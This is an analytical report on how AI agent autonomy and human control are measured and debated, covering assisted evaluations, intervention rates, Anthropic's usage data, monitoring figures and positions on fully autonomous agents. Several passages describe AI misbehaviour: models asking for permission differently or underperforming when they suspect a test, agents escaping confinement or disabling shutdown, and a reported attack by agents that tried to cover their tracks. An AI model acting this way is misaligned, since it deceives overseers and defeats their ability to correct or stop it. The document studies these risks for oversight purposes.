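When `human_input_mode` is set to `ALWAYS`, AutoGen prompts the user for input after every step. But if the developer has also set an automatic reply, the agent may continue after a delay when nobody responds. A reviewer who checked only `human_input_mode` would wrongly think that the agent couldn't proceed without its user.

Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that the number of approval points isn't enough to determine an agent's autonomy. They ask whether an agent that needs approval only after several failed searches is more autonomous than one that needs approval for every mouse click. The answer surely depends on what the person is approving, and it may not be possible to tell that from the code before the agent has a task. Cihon and colleagues also leave out users' competence, which can determine whether an approval step helps.

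Code inspection also misses behaviour that appears only when the agent runs. Code can show that an agent is able to ask its user questions, but if a model decides when to ask, the agent might ask twenty during one job and none during the next. An agent might also change its surroundings in ways that affect its later choices. Feng, McDonald and Zhang therefore accept code inspection as a preliminary check but want a test in which a user is present.

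Cihon and colleagues report that most developers in the trial kept AutoGen's default settings for human oversight, which suggests that whoever sets a framework's defaults has a lot of influence over how much control people keep. The tool platform Composio, however, repeatedly overrode the default that runs an agent's code in a Docker container. The trial covered only ten applications, and some were platforms on which users can build agents with different settings. Cihon and colleagues propose using AI to grade many more applications and comparing the grades with tests of running agents.

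### Assisted evaluation

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes an assisted evaluation in which a standby user, either a person or another AI agent, can help the agent being tested. The aim is to find the least user involvement the agent needs to reach a chosen success rate, *T*.

1. The testers choose *T* and a set of tasks.
2. The agent attempts the tasks without any help. If it reaches *T*, it is L5, the level at which the user is an observer.
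3. If it falls short, the testers repeat the tasks with a user who does what an L4 approver would, such as approving or rejecting actions. The user keeps a record of everything they do.
4. If the agent still falls short, the user also does what an L3 consultant would, such as giving feedback and stating preferences. Further rounds add the work of a collaborator (L2) and then an operator (L1).
5. Once the agent reaches *T*, the testers use the records to decide which level best describes the user's involvement.

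Grading an L1 agent this way takes five rounds. To save money, testers can start at the level they expect and then move up or down.

Here is an example with invented results.

| Round | What the user may do | Tasks completed (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 55% |
| 2 | Approve or reject actions | 72% |
| 3 | Approve, and also advise when consulted | 86% |

The same agent gets different levels depending on *T*. With *T* at 80%, the agent first passes in round 3, so its user is a consultant and the agent is L3. At 70%, it passes in round 2, so its user is an approver and the agent is L4. At 50%, it would pass alone and be L5.

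The grade also depends on capability. Suppose the developers replace the model with a better one that completes 82% of the tasks alone, without changing any approval step or any question the agent asks the user. If the threshold is 80%, the agent moves from L3 to L5.

This is hard to reconcile with Feng, McDonald and Zhang's definition, by which even a very poor research agent is L5 if it never consults anybody. In the test, such an agent fails the first round, and it can't take part in the later ones unless its developers give the user some way to intervene. Conversely, an agent built to consult the user constantly could pass the first round by carrying on when nobody answers, and be rated L5.

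The trouble seems to come from combining two quantities. Feng, McDonald and Zhang want to measure the involvement that an agent requests, but their procedure finds the minimum that it needs. A cautious agent may waste people's time by requesting a lot of help that it doesn't need. An overconfident one may never ask for help when it needs it, which is much more dangerous. Testers could report both quantities by logging every request, including those that the user ignores.

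The results also depend on who helps the agent. If an experienced economist rather than a student advises the agent in round 3, its reports will probably be better, and it will look more autonomous at a given threshold. Using an AI system in place of the user would make the rounds cheaper and more consistent, but the system wouldn't get bored as a real approver might.

Small samples are also a problem. If the 72% came from 100 tasks, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 63% to 81%, which includes both thresholds. Testers would need almost 2,000 tasks to show that a true rate of 72% is above 70%, and OSWorld has only 369. A single grade hides all this, so it would be better to publish the success rate for each round, along with the number of tasks.

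The full set of rates is also more informative about control. In the example, approvals raise the success rate by 17 percentage points. That might be because the user catches bad actions, or because the agent is stuck until someone clicks "yes". An extra round in which a program approves everything automatically would distinguish the two. If the agent still completed 72% of the tasks, the user would be contributing only permission, not judgment.

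Assisted evaluation would be a good way to handle an agent that is one trivial approval short of a company's capability threshold. It would show how little the approval contributed, which a pass or fail result can't do. But the method is still a proposal. Feng, McDonald and Zhang describe the procedure as a sketch and report no results from real agents.

### Counting hours, interventions and well-timed questions

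METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study of how much AI speeds up researchers, comes closest in practice to an assisted evaluation. Participants each had eight hours of active working time to make the same program for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant to one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5.

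Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Like an assisted evaluation, this comparison holds the result constant and measures how much human work it takes. Hours are easier to measure than roles, which require someone to decide whether a remark was "feedback" or "collaboration".

But the number of hours saved doesn't measure how much control passed to the model. The 3.6 hours that Fable 5 saved might otherwise have been spent typing and waiting, or choosing which improvements to try, and only in the second case would decisions have passed to the model. A person could also spend just ten minutes on the task and still make every important decision. The study was a pilot with a single task, so it is better evidence that the method is workable than that other research would see the same speed-up.

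A more direct approach is to count how often people step in. Lassiter and Bent describe a "human intervention rate", the share of tasks in which a supervisor must approve, reverse or otherwise correct something. A related measure divides the number of interventions by the number of steps. If an agent does 20 tasks in 400 steps, and people intervene eight times across five of the tasks, the rates are 25% per task and 2% per step.

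These formulas, listed as safety measures, are the only ones in their discussion of autonomy that count people's involvement. A low rate could mean that the agent rarely needed correcting or that nobody was paying attention. Test designers can partly resolve this ambiguity by planting errors and checking whether the supervisor catches them. Without a check like this, a company could lower its intervention rate by giving its supervisors less time. The rates also count a routine approval the same as an emergency reversal of a bad payment.

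Knowing whether an agent asks at the right moments would be even more useful. The confidence metrics that Lassiter and Bent group under predictability come close to measuring this. One of them, discrimination, is the share of all possible pairs of one success and one failure in which the agent was more confident about the success.

Suppose an agent does five jobs. It succeeds at three, with stated confidence of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and fails at two, with confidence of 0.7 and 0.3. Pairing each success with each failure gives six pairs. The success has the higher confidence in five of them, so the score is 5/6, or about 0.83. If its developers made the agent consult someone whenever its confidence was below 0.75, it would ask about both jobs it failed and, unnecessarily, about one it completed successfully.

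A score near 0.5 means the agent's confidence is no better than chance at picking out the jobs that need a person. This matters most for agents in the middle of the autonomy scales, such as Mirsky's surgical robot. The score doesn't depend directly on how often the agent succeeds, so a mediocre agent can score higher than an excellent one if its confidence better identifies the jobs that need a person. But the score measures only whether the agent could tell when to ask. An agent might state low confidence and go ahead anyway, so testers would have to check for that separately.

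### Agents that suspect a test

All tests that run an agent rely on it behaving in much the same way in real use. That assumption is weaker for a model that identifies its situation as a possible test, and models sometimes do this explicitly in their output during evaluations.

A model whose output mentions that it may be in a test might still act exactly as it would have otherwise. Testers can't easily tell whether the suspicion changed its behavior, especially if it comes up so often that they have few runs without it for comparison.

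A model that suspects it is being tested can distort some measurements more easily than others. It could deliberately do worse than it is able to, but it can't complete a task that is beyond it. It can much more easily change how often it asks for permission. An agent could consult its user before every deletion when it suspects a test and stop doing so in ordinary use. Its success rate might be the same in both settings while its intervention rate was completely different. Assisted evaluations and tests of handoffs, which come closest to measuring control, are therefore especially vulnerable to this distortion.

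A model may act differently when it suspects a test, but code inspection avoids this problem because the model isn't running when a reviewer reads the program. A harness that blocks every deletion without a signed approval does so whether or not the model suspects a test. But when the model itself decides whether to ask, the reviewer can't tell from the code what it will decide. Testers can make their tasks look more like ordinary work and compare how an agent asks for help in tests with how it asks in real use. A large difference would be good reason to distrust the grade.

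## What records of deployed agents show about the transfer of control

Comparing tests of an agent with its ordinary use requires records of that use. The agent's developer can log how long it runs, what it does with its tools, and when a user approves an action, interrupts the agent or takes over. Benchmarks leave out these user actions.

Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on two sources. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, provides complete sessions, but people use it overwhelmingly for software. The public API, through which other companies connect their own software to Claude, covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic can't reliably link one request to the next. It therefore analysed 998,481 individual tool calls without seeing the whole jobs they belonged to. Privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff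 from inspecting the data, so Claude read and classified it.

### How long agents run

A "turn" in Claude Code starts when Claude begins to work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled by mid-February and the new users brought different work.

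Anthropic argues that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". Its main evidence is that the length of the longest turns grew smoothly, without a jump at each new model, so it concludes that better models can't be the whole explanation. This is plausible, but the curve would also be smooth if users switched to new models gradually.

The figures for Anthropic's own staff are somewhat better evidence because they include task outcomes. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and Anthropic's employees presumably know the tool better than most customers do.

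Run length is a weak measure of how much control a user has handed over. Anthropic sells a fast mode that generates output 2.5 times as quickly. If generating text took up all of a 20-minute turn, the same turn would take eight minutes in fast mode, though the user had handed over the same decisions. Run length also doesn't show whether the user was reading each line as it appeared or was away. These run lengths aren't comparable with METR's time horizons, which are measured in human working time.

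### Approving less and interrupting more

By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action. Users can turn on automatic approval, and they do so more often as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while those with around 750 used it in over 40% of sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

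Interrupting an agent is partly a substitute for approving each of its actions, so interruptions can become more common when users turn approval off, even if no one is watching more closely. Suppose Claude is about to edit the wrong file. A user who approves every action can refuse the edit before it happens, while a user who has turned approval off has to notice the mistake and stop the run.

Anthropic interprets the higher interruption rate as a sign of active monitoring. That may be true of many users, but the averages don't show that the people who turned approval off are the ones who interrupt. The averages could be the same if nobody watched two-fifths of experienced users' sessions and people interrupted the other three-fifths more than before. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start than those who stopped after ten.

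Many interruptions were not corrections. Users gave missing technical context or corrected Claude in 32% of interruptions, but in 17% they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the 32% holds for experienced users, they interrupted to supply context or a correction in only about 3% of turns.

Anthropic concludes that people need to be able to monitor an agent and intervene, but that regulators shouldn't require them to approve every action. This is reasonable for software, where a user can run the tests and restore an earlier version, but it would be a poor rule for work that is hard to check or undo. Anthropic acknowledges that users may move away from approvals more slowly where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

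### When Claude stops itself

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic examined 500,000 completed turns to find out why Claude stopped. The last column of the table is an interpretation of what the user had to contribute.

| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops | What the user contributes |
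|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | A decision |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Information |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | A clearer goal |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | Access |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | Permission |

In nearly half the stops, therefore, the agent handed a decision about the goal or the approach back to the user. In another 23%, it asked for access or permission, and the user may need little judgment to click "yes".

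These figures suggest that Claude can sometimes recognise when it is uncertain, but they don't show that it asks at the right moments. Anthropic concedes that some questions may be unnecessary and that product features such as Plan Mode might affect the results. The records also can't easily show how often Claude should have asked but didn't.

### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) comes closer to measuring control because it counts decisions. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to Claude or the user. It also separated planning (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) from execution (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run).

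On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Most of these users set the goal and left the steps to the agent. In the login repair, the user would typically choose the fault to fix and decide when it was fixed, while the agent found the files and wrote the code.

The 70% figure may overstate people's control. If Claude proposes three approaches and the user picks one, the classifier could reasonably credit the user with the decision, even though Claude chose the options. Johnson and colleagues made this objection to the early automation levels, and it applies here because offering a choice is Claude's most common reason for stopping. A simple count also gives a minor choice the same weight as one that determines the whole project.

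The study's more serious gap is that it includes only interactive sessions. Anthropic says that non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity. People have presumably handed over the most control in those runs.

Claude did more work per instruction for users who knew more about the task. It took about five actions after a typical prompt from a novice and 12 after one from an expert. Novices reached "verified success", which requires evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so users whose sessions went well may have looked more expert. The results still fit the idea that delegating many steps works better when the person can specify the job and recognise a bad result.

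### Which actions are at stake

The February study also covered agents on the public API. Claude estimated that 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and that 73% had a human involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, with Anthropic giving the example of sending an email to a customer.

The low rate of irreversible actions is less reassuring when counted by job, because one job can include many actions. An agent might read 40 files and make nine reversible edits before sending one email. If every job took 50 tool calls and none included more than one irreversible call, a rate of 0.8% would mean that 40% of jobs had an irreversible step. The real proportion is unknown because Anthropic couldn't group the calls into jobs. Long coding jobs also contribute many more calls to the sample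 than short jobs, and software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls.

The figure for human involvement is probably too high. When Anthropic checked the classifications, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. However, a customer's employee might review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it, and the figure would miss that review.

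Humans were also less involved in harder work, partly because it is impractical to approve each of several hundred steps. Claude found some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into a form computers can run).

Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Most calls were low-risk, and few groups of similar calls scored high on both. Autonomous cryptocurrency trading averaged 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk, which seems low if the trades used real money. Anthropic couldn't tell whether they did, and it believes many calls that appeared to steal data were security evaluations. Records of use can therefore include tests, which makes them less useful for checking whether agents behave differently outside tests.

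Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports on research by three independent groups, including teams at Stanford and Oxford, that examined about 250,000 conversations with Claude. In more than half of them, people delegated consequential tasks. This is consistent with the 0.8% figure, since a task can matter a great deal even if every step is reversible.

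### The AI Agent Index

Usage records from one developer can't show how its competitors' products divide control. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) compares 30 prominent agents using public information and correspondence with their developers. According to AgentWiki's *Agent Index*, seven expert annotators filled in 45 fields on topics such as each product's design, capabilities and safety features.

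The AI Agent Index gives these ranges for autonomy. They appear to use Feng, McDonald and Zhang's five levels, in which the user's role changes from operator (Level 1) to observer (Level 5).

| Type of agent | Autonomy level |
|---|---|
| Chat | 1–3 |
| Browser | 4–5 |
| Enterprise, during design | 1–2 |
| Enterprise, once deployed | 3–5 |

A chat agent usually returns control to its user after each reply, while a browser agent may click through a dozen pages to complete one request.

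Enterprise agents get two grades because people's role changes once the agent is in use. An employee might build an agent for refund requests step by step, testing each rule, and then leave it to process whatever arrives. A reviewer who saw only the design stage would think that people had kept close control. But people's role after deployment ranges from consultant to observer, so a buyer would need to know how a particular agent is set up.

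The grades are based mostly on what developers disclose, so they show what a product allows better than they show what its users do. For example, a Claude Code user who approves every command is close to an operator, while one who turns on automatic approval and walks away is much closer to an observer. The Index is useful for comparing the options developers offer, but usage records are needed to find out which ones people choose.

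### Writing Anthropic's code and leading its research

Anthropic's records of its own staff's work show how far the transfer of control can go inside a company that develops agents. In an October 2026 securities filing, reported by Infobae, Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Such percentages depend on what one counts. The Next Web covered a June report under the headline *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, while The Decoder's headline about the same report put the share at over 90%.

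Writing code is also different from directing the work. If an engineer dictates every change to the login program and Claude types it, Claude has written all of the code but decided almost nothing. Anthropic's June report, *When AI builds itself*, separates engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training, from research. The Next Web describes everyday research as largely a chain of decisions about what to do next.

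Anthropic tested Claude on decisions of this kind at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web, Claude "matched the human's judgment" 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The article also describes the test as measuring whether Claude could pick a better next step than the researcher, which is different from agreeing with them. Under either description, the test measured Claude's capability and doesn't establish who makes these decisions in practice.

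In September, Anthropic published figures on how much of its AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates computing power. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that the first measure uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous). Claude "leads" a task at AL4, where it can complete most of the work from a high-level prompt and people only supervise.

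By this definition, Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or higher, and none was fully autonomous. The 26% figure comes much closer to measuring control than the share of code does, but people still chose the general aim of that work and could presumably reject the result. "Only supervise" could describe an engineer who follows every step or one who glances at the final chart.

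Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude grader assigned the level. Using a separate grader is sensible, but two copies of Claude could easily make the same mistake. If they tended to report human involvement where there was none, as Claude did in the February study, the 26% figure would be too low. If the written records omitted decisions that people made in conversation, the figure would be too high. The rise since February is probably more dependable than either figure alone, if the errors stayed roughly the same.

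Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, so that they can monitor these measures and report incidents. For now, the closest thing to an outside check is METR's autumn assessment, which concerns speed rather than control. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

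Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that Anthropic seems to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. This is compatible with the 26%, since research can speed up a great deal while people still direct most of it. Mowshowitz also quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may almost fully automate it by the end of the year. The prediction of near-full automation is much less certain, because Anthropic had not yet recorded any fully autonomous work to extrapolate from.

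Anthropic's oversight figures suggest that people can inspect little of this activity. IT之家 reports that an automated monitor checked over a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 actions. Other monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and roughly the 50 most urgent, or one in 2,000, go to a person. The employees who assigned the work may well read much more of it, but these figures don't include that.

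## Whether fully autonomous agents should be built

Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. They argue that "semi-autonomous" agents, over which people keep some control, offer a better balance of benefit and risk. At Anthropic, people can check only a small fraction of what the company's internal agents do.

### Fourteen values

Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about what agents are, what they can do and what good or harm they might cause, from sources such as research papers, product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news articles. They identified the benefits repeatedly promised in these sources, and chose 14 values for which the sources described benefits, risks or both. They then judged how each value would change between the lowest level of the Hugging Face scale, where a program simply displays a model's text, and the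 highest, where an agent writes and runs its own code.

Some risks, such as false statements, come from the language model and exist at every level of autonomy. According to the main text, risk increases with autonomy for nine values, and autonomy brings both risks and opportunities for five.

| Value | Expected effect of more autonomy | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Early errors cause later ones | More risk |
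| Consistency | Programmers determine less of the behaviour, and variations compound | More risk |
| Flexibility | The agent connects to more systems, such as bank accounts | More risk |
| Humanlikeness | People may depend on the agent or trust it too much | More risk |
| Privacy | Personal data can leak in ways people don't control | More risk |
| Safety | The agent creates processes outside the limits people set | More risk |
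| Security | New code causes breaches that developers didn't foresee | More risk |
| Trust | People rely on an agent whose other flaws are growing | More risk |
| Truthfulness | The agent has more say over what counts as true in its environment | More risk |
| Assistiveness | People get more help, but some lose their jobs | Both |
| Efficiency | Accurate agents save time, while inaccurate ones create errors to find and fix | Both |
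| Equity | Agents could reveal unequal treatment, or replace workers | Both |
| Relevance | The agent finds material its users wouldn't have, but may reinforce their prejudices | Both |
| Sustainability | The agent may find new environmental solutions, but running it takes energy and water | Both |

The appendix describes how each value, such as accuracy, is affected at all five levels. A simple processor makes factual errors that a reader can easily check. A system that calls tools may need an expert to fix its mistakes. A multi-step agent can build one misleading conclusion on another until the original error is hard to find. A fully autonomous agent might invent a scenario and act on it, with no possibility of correction.

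Mitchell and colleagues worry most about safety, because safety failures can kill people and one failure can lead to others. For example, an attacker might hijack an agent and make it send confidential information. The attacker could then use that information to damage the user's reputation or finances, and to find more people to attack.

### What the ratings can support

The ratings are structured judgments based on literature and marketing. Mitchell and colleagues didn't measure risk by comparing real agents at different levels, and they didn't estimate how likely or how large the harms would be. The count of nine values out of 14 with rising risk also means little, because the values overlap. For example, one leak of customer data could count against privacy, security, safety and trust.

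The ratings also aren't entirely consistent. The main text rates equity as mixed and humanlikeness as carrying more risk, while the appendix reverses these ratings. The appendix also describes a simple processor's output as completely predictable, although the main text treats inconsistency as a flaw of language models at every level.

A more serious problem is that the most negative entries assume their conclusion, because they describe an agent that nobody supervises or restricts, which is dangerous almost by definition. For fully autonomous agents, the appendix lists unrestricted access to data, errors that nobody can correct and no way to establish trustworthiness. The login agent writes and runs code, but none of this is true of it in its sealed sandbox.

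Mitchell and colleagues conclude that they "find no clear benefit of fully autonomous AI agents". This is a little surprising, since in their appendix they credit such agents with the complete automation of complex processes and potential breakthroughs in sustainability. They may mean that semi-autonomous agents could provide most of the same benefits at less risk. That could well be true, but it is the claim that most needs evidence, and the ratings don't provide any.

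The general direction of the ratings is still plausible. Of two agents with the same skill and access, the one whose mistakes a competent person can catch will usually do less harm.

### A false alarm about 2,000 missiles

The paper's main historical argument is an analogy with nuclear warning systems. In one incident, computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations and command posts prepared for war, until people checked the warning against other systems and found it was false.

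Mitchell and colleagues date the false alarm to 1980, but the news article they cite is about one in 1979. In November 1979, data from a training scenario got into North America's live warning system, and in June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused the system to generate false warnings. The paper may therefore describe one incident and cite an article about the other. The discrepancy doesn't affect the argument, since people discovered the error both times.

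The analogy is a good argument for human checks before a catastrophic, irreversible action. Suppose a warning system raises a false alarm once in 10,000 days, while a real attack, which it always detects, comes once in 100,000 days. The system is right on 99.99% of days, but about ten of every eleven alarms are false, so an agent that launched missiles at every alarm would be disastrous.

However, the people in this story had other warning systems to consult. An officer who saw only the faulty display would have had little reason to doubt it. Similarly, whoever approves an AI agent's actions needs independent information, not just the agent's own summary.

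The analogy is much weaker support for a general ban. The warning computers weren't AI agents, and they had no authority to launch anything. Waiting for a person was also the safer choice, but it isn't always. A self-driving car would be more dangerous if it waited for approval before braking. We also can't tell from close calls alone how often human intervention helps, because they leave out cases where people overrode a machine that was right.

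### When people make the result worse

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* gives some reasons to build agents at its highest level, where the user can only observe and use an emergency off-switch. One is that people may make the result worse when the material is too complex for them to understand. Feng, McDonald and Zhang think the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They argue for an exception when the material is too complex for people, but they don't support it with measurements.

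Suppose an agent chooses the right action 99% of the time. A reviewer who only half understands the work stops 40% of its bad actions, but also 5% of its good ones. Out of 1,000 actions, the reviewer stops four of the ten bad ones and about 50 of the 990 good ones. Review is then worthwhile only if a bad action does more than about 12 times as much harm as a needless refusal, even without counting the reviewer's time. If the agent were right only 95% of the time, the threshold would be about 2.4 times.

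Requiring approval therefore becomes harder to justify as agents improve, unless the reviewers improve too or the stakes are very high. A mistaken nuclear launch would do vastly more than 12 times as much harm as a short delay, so even a poor reviewer would be worth having. The same reviewer would not be worth the delay for an agent that sorts holiday photographs.

Reviewers may also approve whatever they are shown without scrutiny, which undermines the case for stopping one level short of full autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues themselves observe that people are more likely to trust a system wrongly when it is right most of the time. An approval step could therefore be least effective with the most reliable agents. It could even be worse than none if a company relies on it instead of limiting what the agent can access.

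These are good arguments against making people approve every action, but not for removing their ability to intervene. A user who doesn't understand the work can choose not to intervene, and a company can drop routine approvals while keeping a way to correct the agent. Removing the controls helps only if people would misuse them and training or clearer instructions couldn't prevent the misuse.

The argument from closed environments is stronger because it can justify the highest level itself. A laboratory might let an agent run a simulated company for ten simulated years, with no human input, to see what it does. If the agent bankrupts the company, the researchers restart the simulation. Interrupting the agent would protect nobody and would spoil the experiment. But the argument depends on the environment staying closed, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that safety researchers worry about highly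 capable agents escaping such confinement.

### Whether general AI has to be autonomous

Mitchell and colleagues also respond to broader arguments for fully autonomous agents. Some people hope that such agents would help scientists understand human intelligence, or compensate for human error and irrationality. Others see them as part of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which might help address climate change and hunger, and bring large economic gains. The philosopher Totschnig, whom they cite, holds that an AGI would be fully autonomous. If so, anyone who opposes fully autonomous AI must also oppose AGI.

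They reply that any AGI developers build should not be fully autonomous, because "humans should always maintain some level of control". This works if developers can withhold autonomy from a capable system, as ExxonMobil does with its agents.

But the reply doesn't really address the claim that autonomy is part of AGI. If an AGI would inevitably choose its own goals, its developers might not be able to withhold autonomy, and the consistent position would be not to build one. Mitchell and colleagues don't explain why the claim is wrong. It probably is wrong under Morris and colleagues' definition of AGI as matching people across a wide range of tasks, since that definition doesn't include goals. The claim is harder to dismiss for a system that can revise its own goals.

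### Contained, aligned and limited

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel take a conditional view. They don't consider full autonomy (A.5) a desirable goal, because it means that the people directing the system lose control. They make an exception for a system that meets three conditions together:

- Its effects on the world are wholly contained.
- Its capabilities are robustly aligned, so that it reliably does what people intend.
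- Those capabilities are significantly limited.

The three conditions work as backups for each other. A mistake inside a perfect container harms nobody outside it, but containers can fail. A limited agent is less likely to find a way out, and an aligned one is less likely to try, or to do damage if it gets out.

The unattended calculator agent would probably meet the conditions, because it can affect very little and its developers can easily test whether it does what they want. A general research agent on the open internet would clearly not meet them. For agents between these two, alignment is the hardest condition to check because, according to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, people may be unable to directly judge the work of agents with complex goals. They suggest new oversight methods and tools for examining a model's internal workings, but they don't say how much evidence of alignment would be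 enough.

The third condition also supports the narrower reading of the A.5 definition, in which "all tasks" means all tasks in the agent's own line of work, because a system with significantly limited capabilities couldn't do every task there is.

For A.4 agents, which work independently only in certain circumstances, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest continuous monitoring and a way for people to override the agent. These measures allow a lot of unsupervised action. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend reliable override systems, as well as clear boundaries and new ways to verify that agents stay within them, so the two papers recommend more similar safeguards than their conclusions suggest.

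### Microsoft's rules on shutdown

Microsoft bases its position on whether people can stop or correct an AI system, not on how much it does alone. In September 2026 the company published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for the models it develops itself. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), the models must never resist correction or shutdown, and must communicate in ways people can understand. They must also treat any violation of the code as a failure, which addresses the concern that AI may go to dangerous lengths to finish a task. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, adds that the models may not hide their reasoning.

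Microsoft published the code as a draft and allowed six weeks for public comments before using it in training. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the code should guide model development from 2027.

The code concerns how a model behaves, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has emphasised the organisation around it. The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026) reports that he wants companies to treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised. In his view, an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task.

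Shutting down an agent reliably requires both a working switch and a model that accepts shutdown. A model that accepts shutdown is little help if nobody has a working switch, and a switch is less reliable if the model might disable it. Training a model to accept shutdown doesn't guarantee that it always will.

Neither requirement rules out long periods of unsupervised work. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) separates "advanced autonomy", the ability to complete expert-level tasks alone, from "loss of control", when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The distinction is useful because an agent could work alone for a month and still stop immediately when told to. However, Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* rejects the idea of an "unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy" in favour of systems that work within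 limits, often in one field.

An observer-level agent with an emergency off-switch could technically satisfy Nadella's rule. It is less clear whether the agent fits the spirit of Microsoft's code. It wouldn't resist correction, but only because its designers had given people no way to correct it.

The right to stop an agent is also of little use if nobody knows it needs stopping. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, the company whose researchers wrote the case against fully autonomous agents, and at times tried to cover their tracks, according to BNN Bloomberg. Microsoft AI's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, told Reuters that the attack was "a warning shot". An off-switch needs monitoring that the agents can't deceive and someone who can respond before the damage is done.

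### What remains once the definition is fixed

Much of this dispute arises because people use "fully autonomous" to describe different kinds of agents. The table applies three of the positions to the same cases. The Microsoft column covers only Nadella's rule and the draft code's ban on resisting shutdown or correction.

| Agent | Mitchell and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
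| Writes and runs code in a sealed sandbox without human input | Against, by the definition in their table, but probably not by the one in their text | Acceptable if also aligned and limited | Acceptable if people can stop it |
| Has live credentials and needs no approval, but people can stop and correct it | Probably against | Possibly acceptable as A.4, with continuous monitoring | Acceptable |
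| Has live credentials, and nobody can stop or correct it | Against | Against | Against |

If "fully autonomous" means an agent with real-world access that nobody can stop or correct, all three positions reject it. The arguments about complex material and rubber-stamping don't justify building one, because they concern approvals, not the power to stop an agent. If the term covers every agent that runs its own code, a ban would include a program that adds up numbers in a sandbox, and the case for such a ban is very weak.

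The main disagreement is about the agent in the middle row. Mitchell and colleagues want people to be able to say "no" to an agent, and an off-switch lets them do so only after it has started. That may be enough for an agent that edits documents slowly and keeps old versions, but not for one that sends payments, because the money may be gone before anyone reacts. Whether to build such an agent depends on how quickly it can do harm, how soon someone would notice and whether they could undo it, and none of the definitions includes all three.

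People could agree on how dangerous a fully autonomous agent would be and still disagree about who has the burden of proof. Mitchell and colleagues think the foreseeable harms already justify a general rule against full autonomy, while Feng, McDonald and Zhang would let developers make the case for particular agents. Researchers could gather more useful evidence by giving the same agent the same work with and without approval steps, and comparing the harm as well as the success rates.

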